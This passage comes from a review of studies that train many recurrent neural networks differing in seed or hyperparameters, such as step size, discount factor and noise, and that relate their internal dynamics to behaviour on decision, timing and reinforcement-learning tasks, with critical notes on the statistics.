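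A unit that distinguishes one feature is classed as mixed-selective if the other feature also affects its firing rate enough. For example, a unit that fires at 10 (auditory) and 9 (visual) on "high" trials, and at 5 and 4 on "low" trials, is choice-selective. The gap between its lowest "high" rate and its highest "low" rate is 9 − 5 = 4, while the average difference between the senses is only 1. If the rates are instead 10 and 6 on "high" trials and 5 and 1 on "low" trials, the gap is 1 and the difference between the senses is 4, so the unit is mixed-selective. Silent units fire less during the stimulus than at their peak before it in all four conditions, and hyper-selective units do so in three of the four.

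### The correlations and the speed-accuracy trade-off

The table gives the correlations across the 200 networks between the number of units in a class and each of the two behavioural measures. These are rank correlations, so the shared variance is in the networks' ranks, not in milliseconds or slopes.

| Units counted | Correlation with accuracy | Shared variance | Correlation with response time | Shared variance |
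|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-selective | −0.30 | 9% | −0.42 | 18% |
| Mixed-selective | −0.29 | 8% | −0.45 | 20% |
| Silent | +0.36 | 13% | +0.49 | 24% |

Networks with many choice- or mixed-selective units tend to be fast but inaccurate, while networks with many silent units tend to be slow but accurate. Each count therefore varies along a speed-accuracy trade-off. These correlations are far from perfect. If the measures are roughly normally distributed, the network with more silent units in a random pair will be the slower one about two times in three.

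Each unit belongs to only one class, so a network with more silent units has fewer left to be choice- or mixed-selective. The three rows are therefore not independent findings, and their shared variances can't be added.

Most of the relation with accuracy may also follow from the relation with speed. Slower networks were also more accurate, so anything related to speed should show some relation to accuracy. Adjusting for response time reduces the correlation with accuracy to about −0.13 for choice-selective units and −0.10 for mixed-selective units, neither of which would be significant with 200 networks. Adjusting for accuracy leaves correlations with response time of about −0.33 and −0.37. (Like the partial correlations for silent units, these figures are approximate.)

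Wierda and colleagues suggest that choice-selective units promote a fast but inaccurate strategy, while mixed-selective and silent units mainly control speed. They base this on a comparison of networks above and below the average on each measure, in which accurate and inaccurate networks differed most clearly in their number of choice-selective units. The correlations don't support this distinction, because choice- and mixed-selective units have almost the same correlation with accuracy, and silent units have a larger one.

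The networks trade speed against accuracy even though the researchers applied the same decision threshold to all of them. This is possible because, in the drift-diffusion model, amplifying the outputs has the same effect as lowering the boundary. With a boundary of 1, doubling both the drift rate and the noise from 1 to 2 reduces the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. Halving the boundary instead gives the same figures.

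Training allows such differences because it ignores the outputs during the first 200 ms of the stimulus, so it does not penalize a network for raising them early or late. Networks with more choice-selective excitatory units might have stronger amplification. Fitting a drift-diffusion model to each network could test this conjecture. With the noise fixed at 1, as is usual, stronger amplification would appear as a lower fitted boundary.

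The third behavioural parameter, bias, had no systematic relation with the unit counts. This is unsurprising, since bias favours one choice over the other and the total counts don't record which choice the units prefer. A network with 20 units that prefer "high" and 10 that prefer "low" has the same number of choice-selective units as a network with 10 that prefer "high" and 20 that prefer "low". The difference between the two groups would be a better candidate for explaining bias than their total.

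### How far the controls go

Networks trained without Dale's law, in which any unit could have both positive and negative outgoing weights, showed a similar spread of behaviour and similar proportions of the unit types. The variation therefore does not depend on dividing the units into excitatory and inhibitory ones. Among the original networks, fast and slow ones differed significantly in their excitatory units but not in their inhibitory units. But each network has only a quarter as many inhibitory units as excitatory ones, so chance variation in the inhibitory proportions is about twice as large and a real difference is harder to detect.

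Wierda and colleagues also varied the decision threshold, which is how large the difference between the outputs must be to count as a decision. With thresholds below 0.2, many trials became invalid because the network had "decided" before the stimulus began. With thresholds above 0.25, a relatively large share of trials ended without a decision. These results make 0.2 a reasonable choice, but they don't show whether unit counts would correlate with speed at other thresholds.

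The remaining controls are less favourable. The accuracy result depended on leaving out lapse rates, and the speed result depended on how the researchers classified units. Their alternative classification counted a unit as selective if its activity distinguished choices or senses better than in shuffled data. With thousands of trials, even a tiny preference passes this test, which probably explains why nearly every unit was classified as mixed-selective. A count that is nearly the same in every network cannot correlate with speed. Measuring the strength of each unit's preference would avoid this problem.

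The correlations may also come from the training criterion, because some networks may have stopped training just above it and others well beyond it. Including the number of training steps in the analysis would show whether unit counts and speed both reflect how long a network trained.

### What the external currents test

Wierda and colleagues added constant currents to one group of units at a time, imitating the signals that modulate a brain area. Such signals might explain why mice switch strategies within a session. Extra current to the inhibitory units made networks slower and more accurate, while extra current to all units or to all excitatory units made them faster and less accurate. The bias of individual networks also changed, but in different directions, so the average bias stayed the same.

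They illustrated a switch of strategy by fitting a hidden Markov model, a more elaborate behavioural model in which each state has its own rule relating choices to the stimulus. In an example network, current to the mixed-selective units caused a transition from an "engaged" state, in which choices follow the stimulus closely, to a "disengaged" one. When they instead fitted psychometric curves with lapse rates, the currents often changed the lapse rates but not the slope. The drop in accuracy measured with the simple curve is therefore often not a loss of sensitivity to the stimulus.

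These experiments show that activity in the chosen units can affect behaviour. They don't directly test the correlated property, which is the number of units in a class rather than their activity. Silencing a group comes closer because it removes the units from the network. The table compares the correlations with both interventions.

| Unit class | Networks with more of these units | Extra current to these units | Silencing these units |
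|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-selective | faster, less accurate | faster, more accurate | faster |
| Mixed-selective | faster, less accurate | faster, less accurate | less accurate |
| Silent | slower, more accurate | less accurate | faster, more accurate |

If the number of units caused the behaviour in a simple way, removing choice- or mixed-selective units should make a network slower and more accurate, and removing silent units should make it faster and less accurate. Of these six predictions, only the gain in speed from removing silent units came true. Even that one is doubtful, because one supplementary caption describes only the change in accuracy as significant. (Another caption likewise describes the loss of accuracy from current to mixed-selective units as not significant, although the main text reports it.)

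Despite the mismatch, the number of choice-selective units may still affect response times. When a network develops few such units during training, its other weights adapt to that number, whereas silencing units after training removes signals that the remaining weights depend on. A closer test would change the number during training, for instance by adding a term to the training error that rewards or penalises choice selectivity, and then check whether response times change as the correlation suggests.

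### Weak correlations on an integration task

Turner and colleagues used Maheswaranathan and colleagues' running-total task, also called context-dependent integration. They trained networks of 25, 30 or 35 units from different starting weights, so the networks differed slightly in size as well as in seed. Each network formed an approximate line attractor, as in the earlier study.

Differences between these networks must therefore lie in the details of the attractor. Turner and colleagues let each network settle near the middle of the line, computed the Jacobian there, and derived five internal properties:

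- the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activity occupies after three steps of random input
- the error in reconstructing, from the current state, the input received three steps earlier
- the length of the selection vector, which determines how far an input moves the state along the line
- the correlation between the input weights and the direction of the line
- the magnitude of the second-largest eigenvalue, which determines how slowly disturbances away from the line fade.

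The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along its i-th main direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

Each network's behaviour was tested on five input sequences not used in training. The values in each sequence added up to zero, so a perfect integrator would end at zero, and the squared deviation of the output from zero measured the network's error. Networks with very low training error still differed considerably on these tests. Longer training reduced the differences but did not remove them.

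None of the neural measures correlated significantly with the behavioural ones, and Turner and colleagues concluded that the networks vary along many separate axes. This result is a useful warning against expecting any reasonable internal property to explain behaviour. But the paper gives no coefficients and says only that there were several networks, so readers cannot tell a true correlation of zero from one of 0.3 that the study was too small to detect.

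The list also omits what may be the most relevant property, the largest eigenvalue, λ. An integrator keeps a fraction λ of its total at each step. Suppose the input is +1 for 20 steps and then −1 for 20 steps. With λ = 0.99, the total climbs to 18.2 and ends at −3.3 instead of zero, an error of 18% of the peak. With λ = 0.999, the final error is only 2% of the peak. Small differences in λ between seeds could therefore produce large differences in behaviour. The second-largest eigenvalue, by contrast, describes activity that mostly does not contribute to the total.

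### Sorting networks by type of solution

On other tasks, Turner and colleagues found differences in kind, not only in degree. They first showed how such differences can arise using 10,000 two-unit networks that had to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten time units. Some networks created a stable fixed point near the target, some followed a repeating path that passed near it, and others passed by it and then decayed to zero. The three kinds behave alike up to the time tested in training and differently afterwards. The random starting weights largely determined which solution a network reached.

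They then trained 400 plain recurrent networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three timing and memory tasks. In the interval reproduction task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse, then a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must respond after the same interval has passed again.

Some networks solved this task with a countdown. The Ready pulse starts the state along a path that leads to a response after about 50 steps, and the Set pulse moves the state to the point on that path with the right amount of time remaining. If Set comes after 30 steps, the state jumps back from the point with 20 steps left to the point with 30 left. Other networks used separate regions of state space for the intervals before and after Set, and in some of these the state circled on a closed loop until Set arrived. Both types are accurate on the trained intervals. But when Set comes later than in training, a countdown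 network responds before Set arrives, while a network on a closed loop eventually returns to earlier states, so its state no longer indicates how much time has passed.

#### Reducing the dynamics to a graph

Fixed points are a poor description of such solutions, because the networks keep time through movement and not through rest. Turner and colleagues therefore developed a method that turns each network's dynamics into a small graph:

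1. Run the network from its initial state without further input, and record the states it passes through.
2. Apply the task's input pulses at suitable states along this path.
3. After each pulse, run the network until it repeats itself or almost stops, and add the new path as a branch.
4. Merge branches where they come close together.
5. Apply a list of rules that remove redundant nodes until no further simplification is possible.

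Two states count as close if their distance is small relative to the speed at which the network is moving:

score = 2‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (q₁ + q₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two states, and q₁ and q₂ are how far the network moves from each in one step. If the states are 0.05 apart and the network moves 0.1 per step, the score is 0.5, or half a step. If it moves only 0.01 per step, the score is 5, and the states are less likely to belong to the same path.

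In the final graph, each node represents a region of states with the same output and the same possible past and future. Each edge represents an input or movement without input, and a loop represents a repeating cycle. The graph doesn't show how long each stage lasts, so it can distinguish strategies, but it can't distinguish networks that time intervals well from those that time them badly. The method also tests only input sequences that fit the task, and the merging threshold affects how much detail the graph keeps.

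The four most common graph types accounted for 93% of networks on interval reproduction and 88% on interval discrimination, where the network reports which of two intervals is longer. On delayed discrimination, the eight most common types accounted for only 69%.

#### Predicting the type from trained stimuli

Constructing the graph requires running a network far longer than any trial, which is impossible with an animal. So Turner and colleagues tested whether a network's type could be identified from its activity during ordinary trials. They extracted features such as the curvature and speed of each path and the angle between the paths for different stages of the task. For each task, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 90% of the networks and tested it on the other 10%. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits.

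The predictions were better than chance but far from perfect. On interval reproduction, the classifier often confused the two most common types. Networks of these two types behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only after the response, so activity from ordinary trials contains little information to separate them. On interval discrimination, the classifier could distinguish networks with repeating cycles from those without.

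This result supports the population design more than the integration-task result does, because activity during trained stimuli partly predicted behaviour on untrained ones. However, the predicted quantity is a category rather than a fitted parameter, and it is based on a graph derived from the network's own dynamics. The population also mixes four network sizes. If some types are more common in larger networks, features that reflect size could improve the predictions, so the test is worth repeating within each size.

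### Why the two results differ

The tasks constrain the networks differently. Integration requires the correct total at every time step, and Turner and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on it vary less than those trained on tasks that require an informative output only at the end of a trial. The flash-and-click task is in between, because it requires the same answer for most of the stimulus but leaves the timing of the first rise free, and response time correlated best with the networks' internal properties.

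The choice of measures probably matters even more. Wierda and colleagues measured both unit counts and response times on trained stimuli, and the counts describe how activity separates the choices near the end of the trial, which is closely related to the outputs. Turner and colleagues measured internals near the middle of the line attractor and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs that may push the state well away from it. The linear approximation is less accurate there, so the correlation should be weaker. Noise may also contribute. The flash-and-click networks have noise in every unit, which lets differences in internal activity affect choices and response times, while the equations for the integration networks have no such noise.

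Population size could explain why the two studies' results differ. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 are easy to detect with 200 networks, but a study of a few dozen would miss many of them, especially after correction for testing 25 pairs of measures. The two studies are therefore compatible. Researchers could find out which difference between them matters by computing eigenvalues in the flash-and-click networks, or by training 200 integration networks of one size and including the largest eigenvalue among the measures.

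### Other studies that vary the seed

Studies of this kind remain rare. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) note in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, typically presents only the best individual or the population average. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* (2025) reports that separately trained networks perform binary decision tasks equally well, although some keep track of time with oscillating activity and others with steadily changing activity. To correlate such internal differences with behaviour, researchers would also need to measure finer aspects of behaviour, because the networks' performance is equal.

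Among their 20 rhythm-switching networks, Yamaguti and Nakamura found that those whose units had slower time constants tended to share more units between the beta and gamma rhythms (rank correlation 0.45, p = 0.048). They explain that a network with fewer fast units must use the same ones for both rhythms. With so few networks, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.74. Both measures are internal, so the result does not concern behaviour.

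*Strategies and Representations Developed by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a conference abstract by Liu, Smith and Borisyuk (2025), is closer to the population design. Its networks inflate a virtual balloon for points and lose the points if the balloon bursts. Agents that explored cautiously, inflating the balloon a little longer each time, tended to have more units that responded to recent outcomes. The abstract gives no coefficients or sample size, and the agents trained on several versions of the task, so seed may not be the only difference between them.

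#### Learning models fitted to each network

Two studies fitted learning models to individual networks on a task with four slot machines whose payouts drift over time. Their main model extends the Rescorla–Wagner learner by keeping track of how uncertain each machine's value is. The learning rate is

κ = σ² / (σ² + σₒ²)

where σ² is the current uncertainty about the machine and σₒ² is the variance of single payouts around their mean. If σₒ² = 16, the learning rate is 0.5 for a machine with σ² = 16 and 0.2 for one with σ² = 4, so the learner updates less once it knows a machine well. The probability of choosing machine i is proportional to

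exp(β[μᵢ + φσᵢ + ρHᵢ])

Here μᵢ is the estimated payout of machine i, and Hᵢ measures how often the learner has recently chosen it. The exploration bonus φ is positive if the learner seeks out uncertain machines, and ρ measures its tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward.

*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) fitted this model to 30 networks with the same architecture and training. The fitted values varied widely, from −3.2 to 1.3 for φ and from 6 to 28 for ρ. Some of this spread is estimation error. In the paper's parameter recovery test, the correlation between true and estimated values was above 0.76 for most parameters but only 0.49 for the parameter that sets how quickly habits change.

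The test also used parameter values typical of people. The simulated values of ρ had a mean of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 4.2, whereas the networks' median was 16.6, more than two and a half standard deviations above that mean. Recovery could be better or worse in the networks' range.

In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks at each of six sizes. Across all 180 networks, those with a larger exploration bonus lost less reward through poor choices (r = −0.30). Among the 30 largest networks, which differ only in their random seed, the correlation was −0.11 and not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.26, so the data are compatible both with no relation and with one as strong as in the whole population. Flimm and colleagues suggest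 that these 30 networks performed too similarly for a relation to appear. They had also retrained two of them because of extremely poor performance, which narrowed the range of performance further.

That correlation relates a fitted parameter to performance, not to anything inside the networks. Tuzsus and colleagues also examined hidden activity in their 30 networks and found that signals predicting the next choice weakened when a network explored. They reported this separately from the fitted parameters, but one could test whether the signals weaken more in networks with a higher fitted φ or a lower ρ. With 30 networks, only a correlation above 0.36 would be significant, so the test would need more networks to detect relations as weak as many of those in the flash-and-click networks.

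## Networks trained with different hyperparameters

Flimm and colleagues suggested that their 30 largest networks, which differed only in seed, performed too similarly to show a relation with exploration. Changing hyperparameters can produce a much more varied population, although Huang and colleagues found that networks become more alike when they are larger or more strongly regularized. In *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues varied four hyperparameters and compared each network's behaviour with its number of unstable fixed points. They aimed to model schizophrenia, in which people seem to revise their beliefs too little when circumstances change and too much after a misleading event.

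### The helicopter task

A hidden helicopter hovers somewhere along a line from 0 to 300 and drops one bag per trial. The agent moves a bucket left or right in steps of 10, then confirms its position, which releases the bag. Bags usually land near the helicopter, with a standard deviation of 20, and the reward depends on how accurately the agent catches them.

In the change-point condition, the helicopter has a 12.5% chance on each trial of jumping to a random new position, where it stays until the next jump. In the oddball condition, the helicopter only drifts slowly, but 12.5% of bags land at a random position unrelated to the helicopter's. When a bag lands far from the bucket, the best response is therefore to move the bucket a lot in the change-point condition but only a little in the oddball condition.

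If an agent in the change-point condition knows exactly where the helicopter was on the previous trial, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the helicopter has since jumped is 4% if the next bag lands 20 units away, 68% at 60 units and 99% at 80 units. The agent should therefore follow a very distant bag. In the oddball condition, by a similar calculation, a very distant bag is almost certainly a stray, so the agent should leave the bucket where it is.

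Kumar and colleagues trained plain tanh networks by reinforcement learning. Each network receives the bucket's position, the position of the last bag, the last prediction error (the distance between bag and bucket), the last reward and a signal that identifies the condition. It outputs the probabilities of the three actions and an estimate of future reward. They trained each network for 25,000 blocks of 200 trials with the helicopter visible and another 25,000 with it hidden. They then froze the weights and tested each network on ten more blocks.

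### A learning rate for each trial

The behavioural measure starts from a learning rate for each trial, which is the bucket's movement divided by the prediction error. If a bag lands 60 units to the right of the bucket and the agent then moves the bucket 30 units to the right, the learning rate is 0.5. Unlike the learning rate α of a Rescorla–Wagner learner, it is calculated directly from behaviour, without fitting a model.

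For each condition, Kumar and colleagues plotted the learning rate against the size of the prediction error and took the area under the curve. Their summary measure is

ΔArea = Area(change-point) − Area(oddball)

A high value means that the network follows distant bags when the helicopter may have jumped and ignores them when they are probably strays.

The printed formula for the area does not match this description. It multiplies each trial's learning rate by its prediction error and sums the products. Since the learning rate is movement divided by error, each product is just the movement, and the sum is the distance between the bucket's first and last positions. The figure captions describe an area under the curve, so the mistake is probably in the write-up rather than in the analysis.

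ΔArea can also be the same for very different strategies. A network that never moves the bucket has an area of zero in both conditions, and one that always moves it to the last bag has equal areas in both, so ΔArea is zero for each. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a low value can come from too little updating in one condition, too much in the other, or both.

A fitted Bayesian model could separate these cases, for example by estimating the probability of a jump that the network's choices imply. An agent that assumes a 2% chance of a jump instead of 12.5% would consider a jump only 23% likely after an error of 60 units, instead of 68%, and would therefore update too little. Kumar and colleagues leave fitting such models to their networks and to patients for future work, so the study relates an internal property to a behavioural measure, not to a fitted parameter.

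### Four ways to impair a network

Three of the four hyperparameters belong to the learning algorithm. After each action, training changes the weights in proportion to a signal called the advantage, which is positive when the rewards that follow are better than the network predicted:

A = β(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … − v)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, v is the network's estimate of them, and β scales the signal. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. To move the bucket 100 units, an agent must make ten moves before it can confirm and earn a reward. At the first move, that reward counts for 60% of its value if γ = 0.95 but only 0.1% if γ = 0.5.

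The third hyperparameter is the buffer size, the minimum number of steps the network takes before each weight update. The fourth is the probability of a random reset, which adds noise to the network's state. Kumar and colleagues trained 50 networks with different seeds at each setting. The table gives the average results.

| Hyperparameter increased | What it is meant to represent | ΔArea | Unstable fixed points |
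|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | dopamine signals | rises, is highest at about 0.7 to 0.95, then falls | more, but not steadily |
| Signal scale β | strength of dopamine responses | rises | more |
| Reset probability | disrupted working memory | falls towards zero | fewer |
| Buffer size | capacity of episodic memory | rises up to 50, then falls slightly | more, but not steadily |

The biological labels should be interpreted with caution. In the equations that Kumar and colleagues give, β multiplies every term of the weight update. With plain gradient descent, reducing β to 0.25 would have the same effect as making every training step a quarter as large. Networks with low β might therefore perform badly because they are only partly trained. If unstable fixed points also accumulate during training, the amount of training would be a common cause of differences in both performance and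 the number of unstable fixed points.

The averages also differ from the pattern that motivated the study. In the paper's example, a network with γ = 0.5 updates too little in the change-point condition and too much in the oddball condition. But when the researchers varied each hyperparameter, the areas for the two conditions mostly rose or fell together, with the change-point area changing faster, so most impaired networks would update less in both conditions.

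### Unstable fixed points and behaviour

To find fixed points, Kumar and colleagues set every input to zero except the signal for the condition. They then used Sussillo and Barak's method, minimising the network's squared speed from 2,000 starting states that it had visited during the task. They subtracted the number of unstable fixed points in the oddball condition from the number in the change-point condition and correlated this difference with ΔArea.

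The correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2 for the networks that varied in discount factor, signal scale or buffer size. The paper calls them moderate, but they are weak, accounting for only 1% to 4% of the variance in ΔArea. All three were significant, though weak correlations can be significant in a large sample. If a hyperparameter had six values, for example, the analysis would include 300 networks, and any correlation above about 0.11 would be significant.

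For random resets, the text reports a correlation near zero, but a figure caption describes a positive one for all four hyperparameters. Kumar and colleagues attribute the near-zero value to the fixed-point search adding noise only to the starting states, whereas resets keep disturbing the network during the behavioural test. The number of stable fixed points changed by about the same amount in both conditions, so the difference between conditions was small and had almost no correlation with ΔArea in any of the four groups.

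Each correlation pools networks trained with different values of one hyperparameter, and differences between those settings could have produced it on their own. If the discount factor accounted for 15% of the variance in each measure, and the two measures' averages were perfectly correlated across settings, the pooled correlation would be 0.15 even if the measures were unrelated among networks with the same setting. The averages do rise and fall in similar ways, so correlations within each setting would be more informative.

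Counting fixed points could also introduce bias. The search starts from states that the network visits, and a network that moves its bucket more may visit a wider range of them. It could then appear to have more fixed points because its search had more varied starting points. Repeating the search with more starting states would show whether the counts have levelled off.

### Why unstable points might help

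Near an unstable fixed point, a modest input along an unstable direction can move the network's state a long way. Kumar and colleagues propose that good networks use such directions to amplify the evidence from a distant bag in the change-point condition but not in the oddball condition.

To test this, the researchers took every network state within a distance of 2 from an unstable fixed point and compared the direction in which the state moved next with the leading eigenvector of the Jacobian at the fixed point, along which displacements should grow fastest. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 or −1 if the two directions lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. As controls, they used shuffled states and an eigenvector with an intermediate eigenvalue.

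They report that the similarities have "heavier" tails in networks with γ = 0.95 than in the controls, and conclude that some unstable points steer the activity around them. But the excess kurtosis they give suggests the opposite. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and positive for heavier tails, and it ranges from −0.91 to −0.84 in the networks with γ = 0.95 and from −0.37 to 0 in the controls.

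The conclusion could still be correct. Cosine similarity can't go beyond −1 or 1, so a distribution with many values near both limits is flat or has two peaks, and its excess kurtosis is negative. A uniform distribution from −1 to 1 has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, but so does one from −0.1 to 0.1, where the directions hardly ever align. The average absolute similarity would be a clearer measure.

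The difference between good and poor networks is largest at a jump or a stray bag. When the analysis includes only these states, the values are −0.70 to −0.89 for γ = 0.95 and −0.10 to −0.23 for γ = 0.5, and the second range overlaps with its controls. This difference fits the proposed mechanism better than the weak correlations do. A more direct test would be to push the network's state along an unstable direction just after a distant bag and measure whether the bucket moves further than after an equal push in a random direction.

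### Comparison with patients

Kumar and colleagues applied the same measure to data from an earlier study in which 102 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 32 controls performed the helicopter task. The results depend on the size of the prediction errors included.

| Prediction errors | Patients' updating, change-point | Patients' updating, oddball | Patients' ΔArea |
|---|---|---|---|
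| Above 20 | less (p = 0.02) | less (p = 0.17) | no clear difference (p = 0.55) |
| 20 to 95 | less (p = 0.03) | less (p = 0.04) | not given |
| Above 95 | less (p = 0.15) | more (p = 0.28) | lower (p = 0.047) |

The predicted combination of too little updating in one condition and too much in the other appears only for errors above 95, where neither difference is significant on its own. Patients' lower ΔArea in that range would not remain significant after correcting for testing three ranges. Patients and controls differ in ΔArea by about 0.4 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen patient would have a lower value than a randomly chosen control about 61% of the time.

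The clearer result is that patients updated less in both conditions after errors of 20 to 95. This is closer to the average effect of the hyperparameters than to the example network with γ = 0.5. It does not help identify a cause, because impairing any of the four hyperparameters lowers ΔArea. The patient data also contain no measure of fixed points, so all the evidence for the proposed link between behaviour and dynamics comes from the networks.

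### How the size of training steps selects a mechanism

A hyperparameter can also determine which mechanism a network develops, even when performance stays the same. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) studied the step size, which sets how far each training update moves the weights. Machine-learning papers call this the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the behavioural learning rate. The first version of the study used more than 35,000 networks, and the published version used about 80,000.

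In the main task, a network receives one of two cues for 30 ms and, after a delay, must raise the matching output for 50 ms. Networks solved it in two ways. Some formed a region of slow points, which the state moves through slowly during the delay before it reaches the response and settles at a fixed point. Others formed a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state follows at the speed needed to reach the response on time.

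Limit cycles and slow points produce similar activity and the same outputs during the trial. Afterwards, a network with a limit cycle keeps cycling and responds again, while one with slow points stays at rest. In one example from Kurtkaya and colleagues, a network failed to learn with a step size of 1, formed a limit cycle with 0.01 and slow points with 0.001.

#### Why slow points need smaller steps

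Two models, each with a single trainable number r, explain this result. Both must give no response for time T and then respond for an equal time. In the slow-point model, the state x starts at 0 and changes at the rate x² + r. It responds after time π/(2√r), so the correct value is r = π²/(4T²). In the limit-cycle model, x = sin(2πrt). It responds when x becomes negative, at time 1/(2r), so the correct value is r = 1/(2T).

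In both models, if r is too small, the response comes only after the trial has ended. The error then stays at the same high level when r changes slightly, so training stops. The error also has a sharp corner at the correct value instead of a smooth minimum. Just above that value the slope is still steep, and one large step can carry r down into the flat region.

For the limit cycle, the slope just above the correct value is 6T, and the flat region begins at a distance of 1/(4T) below it. A step of size α moves r by 6Tα, so training is safe only if

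α < 1/(24T²)

The same calculation for slow points gives α < 3π⁴/(32T⁴). Doubling the delay therefore reduces the largest safe step by a factor of 4 for a limit cycle and 16 for slow points.

| Delay T | Largest step, slow points | Largest step, limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0146 | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 0.00018 | 0.00019 |
| 50 | 0.0000015 | 0.000017 |

Lengthening the delay thus shifts the advantage from slow points to limit cycles. The exact delay at which this shift occurs is not very informative, because r has a different role in each model. When the response is much shorter than the delay, the exponent of T becomes 5 for slow points and 3 for limit cycles.

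The large set of networks broadly matched these predictions. Longer delays and larger steps led to more limit cycles, and still larger steps prevented learning. In the first version of the study, the largest step that allowed learning fell roughly as T to the power −2.4, within the range of −2 to −3 that Kurtkaya and colleagues derived for limit cycles.

#### What else changes the mechanism

A small change to the task had a large effect. When networks also had to return their output to zero after responding, nearly all of those that learned the main task formed limit cycles. In one network trained on a simpler version of the task, the dynamics also changed during training. A line of slow points formed first, then bent into a curve and finally became a limit cycle. If researchers stop training each network as soon as it reaches a performance criterion, as Wierda and colleagues did, they might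 stop some networks before such a change and others after it.

These results are relevant to the study by Kumar and colleagues, who made the step size proportional to the buffer size to compensate for less frequent updates. Networks with a buffer of 50 therefore learned with steps ten times as large as those with a buffer of 5. The extra unstable fixed points in the networks with the larger buffer could come from the larger steps rather than from episodic memory.

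Kurtkaya and colleagues did not fit a behavioural model, and they used a rather crude method to classify their many networks. They measured the standard deviation of activity after the trial and classified a network that had learned the task as having a limit cycle if this was at least 0.1. A network with a regular oscillation of amplitude below 0.14 would fall under that threshold and be classified as having slow points.

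Their data nevertheless suggest a useful way to relate mechanism to behaviour. Near the boundary between the two mechanisms, networks with the same delay and step size can develop either one, depending on the seed. Researchers could train a population of networks with the same hyperparameters near this boundary and compare the behaviour of the two groups.

Sensitivity to noise would be a good behaviour to compare. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) sorted memory networks into four types by mechanism and illustrated how noise disrupts each type. In a network with a separate stable point for each memory, noise can push the state into the region that leads to the wrong point. In a network that stores memories along slow paths towards a single fixed point, noise can push the state off the correct path. Fitting a psychometric curve with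 lapse rates at several noise levels might distinguish these failures.

### Learning from rewards or from correct answers

The choice of learning algorithm may have a similar effect. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks of 250 rectified linear units on a task with two noisy signals and a cue showing which one to judge. One group of networks learned from rewards, and the other learned by supervised training, which specifies the correct output at every step. Each network stopped training when it reached 95% accuracy.

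The researchers then kept the stimulus on for much longer than usual and examined where the activity settled. While the set of active units stays fixed, these networks are linear, so the eigenvalues of the weights between those units determine whether the activity settles at a fixed point. If the leading pair of eigenvalues is complex with magnitude above 1, the activity spirals outwards until other units switch on or off, and it ends up in a lasting oscillation.

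Networks trained with rewards often oscillated, especially when the stimulus was weak and ambiguous, while those trained on correct answers nearly always settled into a steady state. A wider spread of starting weights made oscillations much more common in the reward-trained networks but had little effect on the others. Very narrow or very wide spreads sometimes caused training to fail, so the networks at these extremes are only those that trained successfully.

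Kononov and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm is a primary determinant of the mechanism. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the two training procedures differ in more than the source of feedback. Supervised training penalises any change in output before the final step, which could itself discourage oscillations. The paper's table of settings also lists a step size only for supervised training. Given Kurtkaya and colleagues' results, researchers would need to try several step sizes with each algorithm before attributing the difference to rewards.

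The study also reports that oscillations correlate strongly with gains in performance, but it gives no coefficient in the text. Since every network stopped at the same accuracy, the correlation cannot explain differences in final performance. Kononov and colleagues propose that the oscillations are essential to the computation and not a by-product of learning from rewards. They leave the direct test, disrupting or stabilising the oscillations, to future work.

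In the same study, networks trained with rewards had about as many units that preferred positive evidence as units that preferred negative evidence, while supervised networks, which were trained on correct answers, had less balanced numbers. If such an imbalance favours one choice, the psychometric bias should vary more across supervised networks, and each network's bias should follow the difference in number between its two groups of units. The study did not fit psychometric curves, but its trained networks would be enough to test this prediction.

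The oscillations also show why a count of unstable fixed points is hard to interpret. A saddle can separate two decisions, whereas an unstable point with a complex pair of eigenvalues often lies at the centre of an oscillation. Kumar and colleagues counted both types together. Separate counts might correlate better with behaviour, since the two types of point reflect different mechanisms.

### Noise and fitted learning rates

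Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, fitted behavioural models to individual networks. They varied the amount of random noise in each unit, a hyperparameter that applies during both training and testing. They trained 50 networks of 48 tanh units for each condition.

The networks were trained to choose between two slot machines, one paying out on 95% of plays and the other on 5%. These rates never changed within a training game. The test games used payout rates of 80% and 20%, which either stayed fixed or switched between the machines every 25 trials. Networks trained with moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.5) performed much better in the games with switches than networks trained without noise.

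Findling and Wyart fitted a Rescorla–Wagner learner to the networks' choices separately for the fixed and switching games. Their version also updates the value of the unchosen machine, as though it had produced the opposite outcome. The fitted learning rate differed between the two games in the noisy networks but not in the noise-free ones. People also adjust their learning rate when rewards become less predictable. Earlier networks had done so only after training on changing rewards.

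They then compared three models of learning in a game where payout probabilities drift. In the first, the learner updates its values exactly. In the second, each update contains noise of constant size. In the third, the standard deviation of the noise is a fraction ζ of the prediction error, so larger surprises produce noisier updates:

σₜ = ζ|rₜ − Qₜ|

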